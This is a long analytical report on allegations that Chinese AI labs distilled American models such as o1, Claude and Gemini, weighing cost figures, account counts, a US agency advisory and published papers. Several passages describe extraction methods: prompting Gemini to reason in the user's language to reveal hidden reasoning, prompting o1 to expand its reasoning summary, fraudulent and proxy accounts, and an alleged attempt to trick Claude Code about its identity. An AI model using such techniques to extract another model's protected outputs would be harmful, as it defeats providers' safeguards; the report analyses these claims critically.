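The claim of deliberate copying is probably also true, though the public evidence for it is thin. OpenAI could see the accounts, payments and questions, and it had strong reasons not to mislead a congressional committee. Microsoft also reportedly noticed the traffic before R1's success gave American companies a motive to explain it away. But OpenAI and Microsoft were accusing a competitor, and investigators can link an account with a false name to the wrong company. OpenAI and Anthropic made more detailed accusations in February 2026, which Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation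 Campaigns* treats as part of the same pattern. These accusations make deliberate copying before R1 more believable, but they don't establish what DeepSeek did in 2024.

OpenAI's letter and DeepSeek's denial could both be accurate. DeepSeek denied that R1 learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. That denial would still be true if DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to grade answers or clean data, or if its employees had extracted reasoning for experiments that never contributed to R1.

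### What the $5.6 million paid for

R1's apparent cheapness made many people suspect a shortcut. The figure they usually quoted, $5.6 million, is for V3. DeepSeek gave this breakdown in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
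| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |

The total estimates what it would have cost to rent the chips for one training run, which used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. It doesn't cover salaries, earlier experiments or buying a data centre. The House committee cited an estimate by the analytics firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. If so, the V3 cluster made up only about 3% of them.

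People often compared the $5.6 million with a figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in 2023 put OpenAI's bill for training its foundational models at well over $100 million, according to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. But OpenAI has not said in detail what its spending covers, so the two numbers may measure different things. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued V3 was not as cheap as people thought and did not fundamentally change the economics of language models.

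The reported computing time is believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to a model of this kind and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. It estimated the cost at only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumed cheaper computing.

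These cost figures don't show whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's answers. Training on a token takes the same computing time whether a person or GPT-4 wrote it. Copied answers might make the model better, but they wouldn't shorten the training run unless they replaced a larger amount of other text. They would most likely enter during post-training, which accounts for $10,000 of the total. That figure covers only chip rental, so it would be the same if DeepSeek had spent another million dollars on answers from OpenAI.

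DeepSeek first disclosed R1's training cost, $294,000, in the Nature paper. Reuters, in the article on CTV News, reported that R1's training took 80 hours on 512 H800 chips, which comes to about $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The rest is $202,000 for R1-Zero and $10,000 for creating fine-tuning data. Including V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes the cost of staff and failed experiments.

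American officials also doubt DeepSeek's account of its chips. They told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had access to large volumes of Nvidia's more powerful H100s, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Undisclosed chips and distillation are partly competing explanations for R1's performance, although critics often present them as parts of one case against DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had much more computing power than it admitted, distillation need not explain as much of that performance.

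### Does copying explain R1?

The best evidence of where R1's ability came from is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3-Base by reinforcement learning without any example traces. A program graded the model's attempts by comparing mathematical answers with known solutions and running tests on code, so OpenAI's models had no obvious role in the reinforcement learning, even as graders.

R1-Zero reached 77.9% on AIME 2024, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. So even if OpenAI's models had written all of R1's cold-start examples and later fine-tuning data, DeepSeek could have come within two points of the same score without them. The examples probably mattered more for readability. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and DeepSeek used the cold-start data partly to fix this. Copying could have helped DeepSeek turn a capable model with these problems into a popular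 product.

A defender of the copying theory can move the argument back a step, to V3-Base. Subbarao Kambhampati, a referee for the Nature paper, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that this kind of reinforcement learning needs a model that already guesses fairly well, because it teaches nothing when every attempt fails. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt and makes sixteen independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is

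$$1-(1-p)^{16}.$$

When $p$ is 0.1%, the model gets something to learn from only 1.6% of the time. When $p$ is 5%, this rises to 56%. A modest improvement in the base model can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning barely works or works well. V3-Base was already good at guessing answers, and some of that skill may have come from answers on the web written by OpenAI's models.

OpenAI answers in V3's web text may have helped DeepSeek indirectly, but they probably didn't teach its models o1's way of reasoning. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and hid its full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released V3 that December, after almost two months of pretraining, so most of V3's web text was probably older than o1, and the OpenAI answers in it would mainly have come from ordinary chatbots. DeepSeek also found that reinforcement learning greatly improved Qwen2-Math-7B, a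 model older than o1, which suggests that such gains don't depend on o1's outputs.

All of this relies on DeepSeek's description of its own training. Anyone can download and test R1, but its weights include no record of how DeepSeek produced them, so other researchers' attempts to use the method are important evidence. Tunstall said replications by other labs suggested that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples, and that "very high performance" was possible with pure reinforcement learning. DAPO, which other researchers trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 50% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 47% DeepSeek had reached with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Both scores are far below R1's, so the comparison supports the method only at a smaller scale.

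These replications suggest that a developer could use DeepSeek's method to build a strong reasoning model without o1's traces. This makes DeepSeek's account plausible but doesn't rule out that it took some traces. The base models used in the replications may also have learned from chatbot answers on the web.

Copying could still have saved DeepSeek time. Good examples might have spared it some failed experiments, and a strong grader might have improved its data for writing and general conversation. Just Security, which favours sanctions against DeepSeek, acknowledges that outsiders struggle to measure how much capability a distillation campaign adds. But the claim that R1 owed its reasoning mainly to stolen answers fits poorly with R1-Zero and what other labs have achieved since.

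R1 suggests a limit to what leading developers can achieve by protecting their outputs. OpenAI had already hidden o1's reasoning, yet DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, about four months after o1's preview. If R1's reasoning ability came mostly from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning, blocking every suspicious account would have delayed R1 only a little, and a pause by OpenAI after o1 would not have kept DeepSeek from catching up. DeepSeek probably did learn from o1 that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort, and no account ban could have hidden that.

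## What AI companies and US agencies reported in 2026

OpenAI published no count of accounts or requests when it accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025. In 2026, Google and Anthropic released counts from their own service logs. Three US agencies also named six Chinese companies and the American models each had allegedly used. Outsiders still can't check the logs, but they can now consider whether the reported amounts are large enough to matter.

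### OpenAI and Google in February

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American models. According to a Bloomberg article in Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI's internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers, which forward requests and can hide their source. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically, and that it had seen distillation mostly from China and occasionally from Russia.

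*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony to the same committee, quoted other parts of the memo. OpenAI said it had noticed behaviour consistent with distillation from "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university labs. It said they used its models to write training examples, filter data and give feedback in place of humans.

This accusation is broader than the one OpenAI made in 2025, but neither Bloomberg nor Mahmood cites figures from the memo for accounts or requests. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, presents the memo as new evidence in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). It would be more accurate to call the memo a new set of allegations by a company that was in a good position to know.

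Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts sent to Gemini, which normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The people behind the campaign instructed Gemini to think in the language of the user's question, apparently to make it print its full reasoning. Because the questions covered so many subjects, Google thought the campaign was meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning traces.

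The traces could have been valuable. If they averaged 8,800 tokens, as R1's did on competition problems, 100,000 of them would total almost 900 million tokens, though most everyday questions need much less reasoning.

Google didn't say who was responsible. It attributed distillation attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world, whereas American politicians mostly talk about China. It also said that in 2025 it saw no direct attacks on its models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

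### Anthropic's counts

On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic didn't define an exchange, but presumably meant one request and its answer.

In June, Anthropic reported a larger campaign in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the two leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). It called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

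| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests sought | What linked them to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, politically safe rewrites of sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
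| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and their use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks | Not reported |

The description of what Alibaba sought comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank. SCSP stresses that all these counts are allegations by the provider and that nobody has independently verified them. SCSP's total of 44.8 million exchanges is lower than the sum of the four figures, 45.35 million, because Anthropic rounded its February total down to 16 million.

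To attribute a campaign, Anthropic first had to notice that many accounts belonged together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times in identical patterns. The content of the requests also helped, because a single request for expert data analysis with complete reasoning looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts look suspicious.

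Volume per account would have been a poor guide. The Alibaba campaign averaged only about 26 exchanges per account per day, and a programmer with a coding agent can exceed that within an hour. (Anthropic bans accounts and new ones replace them, so individual accounts were probably busier for shorter periods.)

To work out who controlled the accounts, Anthropic compared internet addresses and examined metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three February attributions. The attributions are probably right, because several kinds of evidence agree and Anthropic made specific claims that the companies it named could try to rebut. The public knows less about the Alibaba case, since Freifeld doesn't report how Anthropic linked the activity to Alibaba.

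The account totals call for more caution. Chinese labs bought access from proxy resellers, and Anthropic found that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. If the 24,000 accounts include that network's, most of them also served other people. Anthropic would then have had to decide which requests came from the labs, and it hasn't explained how.

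The counts could also be too low, because Anthropic can count only the activity it detects on Claude. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) said that leading US companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse had had "mixed success".

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. A leading developer that sells access to a new ability may therefore have only a day before trailing developers start collecting answers that demonstrate it. The rest of their delay is the time they need to turn those answers into a better model.

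### How much text the exchanges contain

A developer trains on tokens, so the counts mean little until we convert them. The amount of text is

$$D = E \times n,$$

where $E$ is the number of exchanges and $n$ is the average number of new tokens in each. Anthropic hasn't published $n$. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 in Interconnects, which gave him 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together.

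That may be too high for coding agents. An agent typically resends the whole record of its work so far with each request. If a long run produces a record of 128,000 tokens over 50 requests, each request adds only about 2,500 new tokens. The US agencies later wrote of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which, taken literally, also suggests thousands of tokens per exchange.

| Company | At 2,500 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
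|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.4 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 8.5 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 33 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 72 billion | 288 billion | 720 billion |

The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 totaled 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's exchanges would supply 2% to 19% of that amount, and Alibaba's would supply 3.6 to 36 times that amount. Alibaba could discard 90% of its answers and still have 7 to 72 billion tokens.

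Counting agent runs leads to a similar conclusion. At 50 requests per run, Alibaba would have about 576,000 runs and MiniMax 260,000. SWE-HERO needed 313,000 runs to train a capable coding agent with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make only 3,000 runs, but this comparison is less relevant to DeepSeek because it mostly wanted reasoning and grades that fit into a single exchange.

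Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He guessed that a small team was running an experiment that much of DeepSeek's training organisation didn't know about. In a later post on natolambert, he wrote that a typical fine-tuning set has around a million prompts.

For a small model, 150,000 good examples would still be plenty. The s1 project needed 1,000, and DeepSeek used 800,000 to train its own distilled models. But for a flagship model, 150,000 are enough only for a trial or one specialised skill, while 28.8 million exchanges could provide most of the fine-tuning data.

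### Ordinary use or training data?

All these estimates assume that the companies wanted the answers for training, but they may have wanted some of them for everyday work. The Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. If an engineer with a coding agent makes 300 requests a day, about 2,100 engineers would produce the same traffic, and Alibaba is large enough to employ that many. Programmers in China who want Claude's help would also have to go through resellers, because Anthropic doesn't sell it there.

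NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax both distilled Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to write, analyse and improve MiniMax's own software. It is hard to tell from API traffic whether a customer intends to train on the answers, for reasons Lambert and the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka discuss in a conversation published by Latent Space.

Anthropic replies that the prompts in the February campaigns differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus. The content of some requests is stronger evidence of intent. According to Anthropic, the DeepSeek campaign included requests for Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer it already had, and to grade large numbers of answers against rubrics. Few people outside an AI lab would make either request. The public evidence of intent is therefore strongest for the DeepSeek campaign, even though it was the smallest, and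 it is weakest for the largest campaign.

A lab that intends to train on Claude's answers may also fail to do so successfully. Lambert points out in Interconnects that working out how to use the answers is a research problem in itself. A lab might collect ten million exchanges, find that they don't help, and delete them.

The companies that published these reports also had something to gain from them. Anthropic supports controls on chip exports to China and used its February report to defend them. It argued that rapid progress by Chinese labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, so their progress doesn't prove the controls have failed. It also argued that the controls are more useful because distilling at scale takes advanced chips. OpenAI charges for its best models and competes with DeepSeek, which gives its models away.

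Anthropic can count the requests it receives and would take a serious risk by inventing them, so its counts may be accurate even though it has an interest in the outcome. But its claim about the causes of Chinese progress is an inference about what happened inside other companies, which its logs don't record.

### The September advisory

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI went beyond Anthropic's accusations, adding StepFun and Z.AI to the companies accused of distillation and GPT, Gemini and Grok to the models allegedly distilled. The White House had already complained of industrial-scale distillation in an April memo, but the agencies matched each company with particular American models.

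The agencies accuse DeepSeek of seeking help with legal tasks, creative writing and agents, and Moonshot of seeking help with mathematics and software engineering. Alibaba allegedly wanted to improve customer-service conversations, image creation and programming. The agencies say that StepFun used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agent skills of its Step 4 model, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

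The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' model development, not a supplement to it. But we can't infer from a campaign's scale how much the rest of the training contributed. Even the highest estimate for Alibaba, 720 billion tokens, is about 5% of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. A comparison by volume understates distillation's contribution, because good examples late in training matter more than the average web page. Still, to show that distillation is the core, the agencies would need some estimate of what the models could do without it. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek says it trained without example traces, comes closest to such a test, and it is evidence against the agencies' conclusion.

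Mahmood, who also accuses DeepSeek of distillation, thinks DeepSeek's first campaign probably used a few accounts to produce a few thousand samples. That would hardly count as industrial scale. It also doesn't fit the House committee's earlier statement that DeepSeek staff bought dozens of accounts.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. It does, but the data may not have been expensive to buy. Answers from Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million tokens. At that price, DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would have cost less than $100,000, even using the highest estimate of how many there were. DeepSeek may have bought much more data from other companies. The "true cost" would be far larger if it meant what American labs spent to develop the capabilities, but that would not measure DeepSeek's spending.

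The advisory could be better evidence than the companies' reports, because the NSA collects foreign communications and might know what happened inside the Chinese labs. That could explain how the agencies connect particular teacher models to particular student models. However, the agencies list models and skills without publishing their evidence. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies, like Anthropic, describe prompts that ask a model to narrate the reasoning behind a finished answer. If the agencies got such details from the companies, the advisory partly repeats the companies' claims rather than independently confirming them.

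The agencies date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, whereas Anthropic's letter covers April to June 2026. The two accounts seem to describe different events, so they don't confirm each other, though both may be correct.

### Models that came out too late

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the twelve include two models released after that period, OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

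DeepSeek kept updating its models, and the later versions explain much of the list:

| DeepSeek release | Listed models that were newly available as teachers |
|---|---|
| V3 and R1, December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| Updated R1, late May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 previews; Claude Sonnet 4 had been out for less than a week |
| V3.1, August 2025 | Grok 4; Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 had been out for about two weeks |
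| V3.2, December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The table omits "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI never sold models under those names. The agencies may have meant small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

If "V3" covers the whole V3 family, DeepSeek could have used every model on the list. The MiniMax entry supports this reading, because the agencies say MiniMax improved its M2 model with Gemini 3 Pro, which came out a few weeks after M2 but before the M2.1 update. FDD also mentions that some developers suspected that the updated R1 had learned from Gemini, which is consistent with the two Gemini previews on the list.

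But this explanation fits the list and not the dates. DeepSeek couldn't have used Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the end of September, so the campaign must have lasted well beyond mid-2025. It also couldn't have used that model for any version of R1, because the last one came out in May. The agencies probably combined information from different periods and attached it to DeepSeek's two best-known names. This careless mistake matters because the document's main contribution is identifying who copied what.

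The mistake matters most for the original R1. Of the twelve models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small GPT model were available early enough to help train it. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models on the list therefore add nothing to what OpenAI had already alleged about R1.

The list for Moonshot, which contains 18 models according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, has smaller problems. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, is open-weight, so distilling it requires no deception. Two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, appear to be the same model under its official name and its nickname. Because of the timing, Lambert also doubts the agencies' allegation that Claude Fable 5 affected Kimi K3.

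This suggests that the agencies checked the details less carefully than they should have for such serious charges, but it doesn't show that the campaigns didn't happen.

### Beijing's role and the Chinese replies

The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that the government could have known about the practice without directing it, and that the agencies said only that awareness was likely. US intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%. CyberScoop goes further than the agencies' wording, saying that leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

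The charge that Beijing knows about the campaigns is plausible, because Chinese papers and policy documents discuss distillation openly. If Beijing only tolerates the campaigns, it could perhaps agree to restrain them as part of a wider deal with Washington, but such a promise would be worth less if Beijing organises them.

The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Alibaba didn't immediately respond when Freifeld asked about Anthropic's letter. We can't infer much from their silence, because a company would have little to gain from commenting whether it had broken Anthropic's rules or its engineers had only used Claude to write software.

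China's government has been more outspoken. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, called the September allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that in April the embassy had dismissed the White House's accusations as "pure slander". The embassy did not address the accounts or the traffic in either reply. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that American policy aims to keep access to frontier AI, and the competitive order around it, in line with American interests. That may well be true, but Chinese labs could still have broken the providers' rules.

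### How much the campaigns helped

Independent researchers disagree less about whether Chinese companies tried to distil American models than about how much they gained. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which favours government action, calls the evidence of attempts clear. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that before restricting AI models, policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat.

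Mahmood admits that the effect is hard to estimate, but offers an indirect argument. The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the American frontier, and he thinks independent research would be very unlikely to produce such a steady gap. However, in the small model of catching up described earlier, a follower can keep a steady gap without copying anything.

The gap hasn't been that steady either. Using an Epoch AI chart that combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index, SCSP estimates that the gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. It widened during a year in which, according to the agencies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were all distilling American models, though it might have widened more without distillation. SCSP warns that benchmarks can't separate China's own progress from what its companies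 copied.

Lambert has probably looked most closely at how much distillation helps in practice. In February he found the MiniMax and Moonshot volumes large enough to improve a model meaningfully, but wrote in Interconnects that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in the companies' post-training. He also thought the benefit would be hard to express as time saved. Later, on natolambert, he argued that distillation was becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounted for more of a model's final performance.

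He makes an exception for fields that are new to the trailing lab. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs were far ahead. A first set of answers from a frontier model could give a trailing lab a starting point, although it would still have a lot of training to do. A leading lab that sells a new ability may therefore help trailing labs most at the beginning, when they know least about how to produce it themselves.

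## Traces of distillation in published documents and in models

Outsiders can't inspect a provider's logs, but they can read what developers publish and test the models they release. Published papers are good evidence that researchers trained on American models' answers, because the researchers describe doing it. Tests on finished models are harder to interpret, mainly because the web now contains a lot of AI-written text.

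### What Chinese researchers disclosed

A November 2026 Reuters review covered company filings, job advertisements and government documents as well as papers and patents. According to the article on AsiaOne, Chinese companies have written software to automate distillation, and specialist workers prepare the training material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

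*O1 Replication Journey* (2024) describes a Shanghai Jiao Tong University project that turned about 5,000 of o1's answers into 10,750 bilingual examples. Since many of the examples are translations, the set contains far fewer distinct solutions than its size suggests. The researchers used it to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which then outperformed o1-preview on AIME, a mathematics competition. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, identifies the teacher as o1-mini. That model also beats o1-preview on AIME, so the result doesn't show that the student surpassed its teacher.

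The model showed users only a summary of its reasoning, so the researchers prompted it to expand the summary into a longer chain of thought. They date their work from September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, to November 22. Hiding the reasoning therefore protected OpenAI from a university group for about ten weeks, at least in competition mathematics. The researchers warned that developers who rely on distillation could be left waiting for other people's breakthroughs. For the same reason, a follower that mostly copies would slow down if the leader paused.

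Alibaba's own researchers described a more routine process in *DistilQwen2.5* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025). They started with public and in-house collections of questions and answers. They used Qwen-max, an Alibaba model, for Chinese text and GPT-4 or GPT-4o for other languages. These models wrote new questions of the same type. For example, a question about Newton's first law might lead to one about Kepler's third. The models also reworded questions, added step-by-step reasoning to answers on difficult problems, selected the most useful examples and checked facts. The researchers then trained small Qwen models on the results. In a second stage, these small models learned to match the output probabilities of larger Qwen models.

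The table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of chat answers.

| Student's parameters | Before | After training on text | After also matching probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.5 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.7 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| 3 billion | 18.0 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| 7 billion | 31.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |

More than 90% of the gain came from the text stage at every model size. But that stage used both Alibaba's and OpenAI's models, so we can't tell how much GPT-4 contributed. Some of the gain may also be in style. On another chat test, the smallest student's score for mathematics stayed at 4.65 out of 10, and its score for coding rose only from 4.00 to 4.08.

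The paper shows that Alibaba's cloud division openly trained Qwen models on answers from OpenAI's models, but it doesn't show that Alibaba trained its flagship models this way.

The Meituan project taught a model to coordinate other models. *AgentConductor* (2026), which appears to be the paper Reuters describes, uses a small model to organise a team of AI agents to solve a programming problem. The model writes a plan specifying which agents work at each step and which earlier results they receive. For example, one agent might choose a strategy and another write the code. The last step always tests the code. According to Reuters, GPT-4o supplied plans for training the model.

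GPT-4o was almost two years old by then, and some trailing developers have used even older teacher models. In an earlier review carried by MyJoyOnline, Reuters examined more than 80 papers and patents and found Chinese military researchers training models on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one case, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), a unit of the People's Liberation Army used GPT-3.5 to develop a small model for processing sensitive data on military networks.

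GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, but it was a good enough teacher. The unit probably wanted a model it could run itself, since sending military secrets to OpenAI would risk exposing them. A pause in frontier development would not prevent this kind of distillation.

The published examples don't settle how much distillation helped China's best models. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason those models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The projects Reuters describes used small or specialised student models, or a university's version of an older Qwen model. The dispute is about flagship models, whose developers publish much less about their data.

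### Beijing's manufacturing policy

In January 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and seven other agencies issued *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a plan to spread AI through manufacturing. An appendix encourages companies to do "model training, fine-tuning, quantization, and distillation" in the cloud, and to run lightweight models on local devices where they need quick responses.

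This is distillation for its original purpose, making a large model smaller and cheaper. A factory might use a large Chinese model to train a small one that runs inside a camera and spots scratches on phone screens. The passage doesn't name any teacher model, American or otherwise.

Another part of the appendix, closer to the disputed practice, encourages manufacturers to work with outside companies on synthetic data and "deep chain-of-thought datasets". Such data could come from DeepSeek's open-weight models, human experts, or Claude. The guidance also tells companies to consider a model's origins and prefer trustworthy ones, which would probably favour Chinese teacher models.

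The document's call for "secondary innovation" concerns building on AI that factories already use. The term may still raise suspicion, because translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explain that it is a euphemism for acquiring foreign technology, sometimes by copying or stealing it. The policy shows that Beijing wants companies to know how to distil, which makes a general Chinese ban on the technique unlikely, but it is poor evidence that Beijing ordered them to distil American models.

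### Finding 3 of the House report

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Its third finding is that much of China's "apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and that American firms help supply the training data.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees cite the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI for the claim about extraction. They cite a Forbes article for the claim about data and treat it as reported but unconfirmed.

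The first part of the finding therefore seems to add little public evidence to the advisory, which didn't publish evidence for its own claims. The committees may have evidence they couldn't publish. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees drew on classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex. But the company records they obtained came from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which use Chinese models and would know little about how Chinese labs trained them.

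The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes figure reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Some of these firms also supply practice environments for reinforcement learning, but the sources give no separate estimate for those. Dagher (2026) complains in the Lawfare article *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that US policymakers restrict chips but ignore such data sales.

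Buying data from these firms isn't distillation unless the firms get it from a closed model. Such purchases are also another possible explanation for Chinese progress, which weakens the first part of the finding. If the four campaigns Anthropic reported produced about 1.1 trillion tokens, the highest estimate, that text would have cost about $28 million at $25 per million tokens. Input charges could add a lot, especially for coding agents, but the labs may well spend more on lawful American data than on Claude. Spending is only a rough guide to value, because a dollar buys much more text from a model than from a human expert.

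### Evidence about Western developers

American papers also report plenty of distillation. Stanford's Alpaca project trained on an OpenAI model's answers in 2023, and the s1 project used Gemini's reasoning traces. Some of this work has been used in Chinese models. Wang and colleagues' starting data included a cleaned version of the Alpaca dataset, so OpenAI's answers reached Alibaba through Stanford as well as through the API. *O1 Replication Journey* also lists New York University among its authors' institutions.

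Papers like these are better evidence about universities than about leading companies, which rarely publish their training data. Elon Musk's admission in court that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models is therefore unusually valuable, because it came from the head of a large American developer.

China's commerce ministry made a broader accusation in July, saying that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises" had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). This is plausible, because many Chinese models are open-weight and cheap to use as teachers, and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 this way. But the ministry introduced the claim with "it is understood that", which gives outsiders nothing to check. Such distillation also breaks no rules where the licence allows it.

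American companies can also be secretive about their models' origins. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model in its Cursor coding product, on a base model from Moonshot. According to the House report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. This isn't distillation, because Anysphere started from Moonshot's weights, but Composer 2 could have inherited anything the base model had learned from Claude.

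### When a model gives another model's name

The simplest test for distillation is to ask the suspected model what it is. A DeepSeek model identified itself as an OpenAI model, which the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats as proof of distillation.

A careful version of this test would ask the question many times, in different wordings and languages, without first giving the model a name. It would also put the same questions to models that nobody suspects. The comparison matters because a wrong name is good evidence only if other models seldom give it:

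$$\frac{P(\text{distilled} \mid \text{wrong name})}{P(\text{not distilled} \mid \text{wrong name})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong name} \mid \text{distilled})}{P(\text{wrong name} \mid \text{not distilled})} \times \frac{P(\text{distilled})}{P(\text{not distilled})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that we start with a 50% chance that a model was deliberately distilled, and that 60% of deliberately distilled models give the wrong name. A wrong name then raises the chance to 97% if only 2% of other models give one, but only to 60% if 40% do.

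A model trained on web pages may call itself ChatGPT because AI assistants in text posted online often give that name when asked. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages it used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 calling itself ChatGPT is therefore good evidence that it learned from text written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek doesn't deny, but weak evidence that DeepSeek collected that text on purpose.

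A model that gives its own name correctly provides even weaker evidence about whether it was distilled. A distiller can delete every mention of Claude from its data with a simple search, or later train the student to give its own name. If MiniMax tried to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product, as the US agencies allege, the answers it collected may already have contained MiniMax's name.

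### Similar style and similar answers

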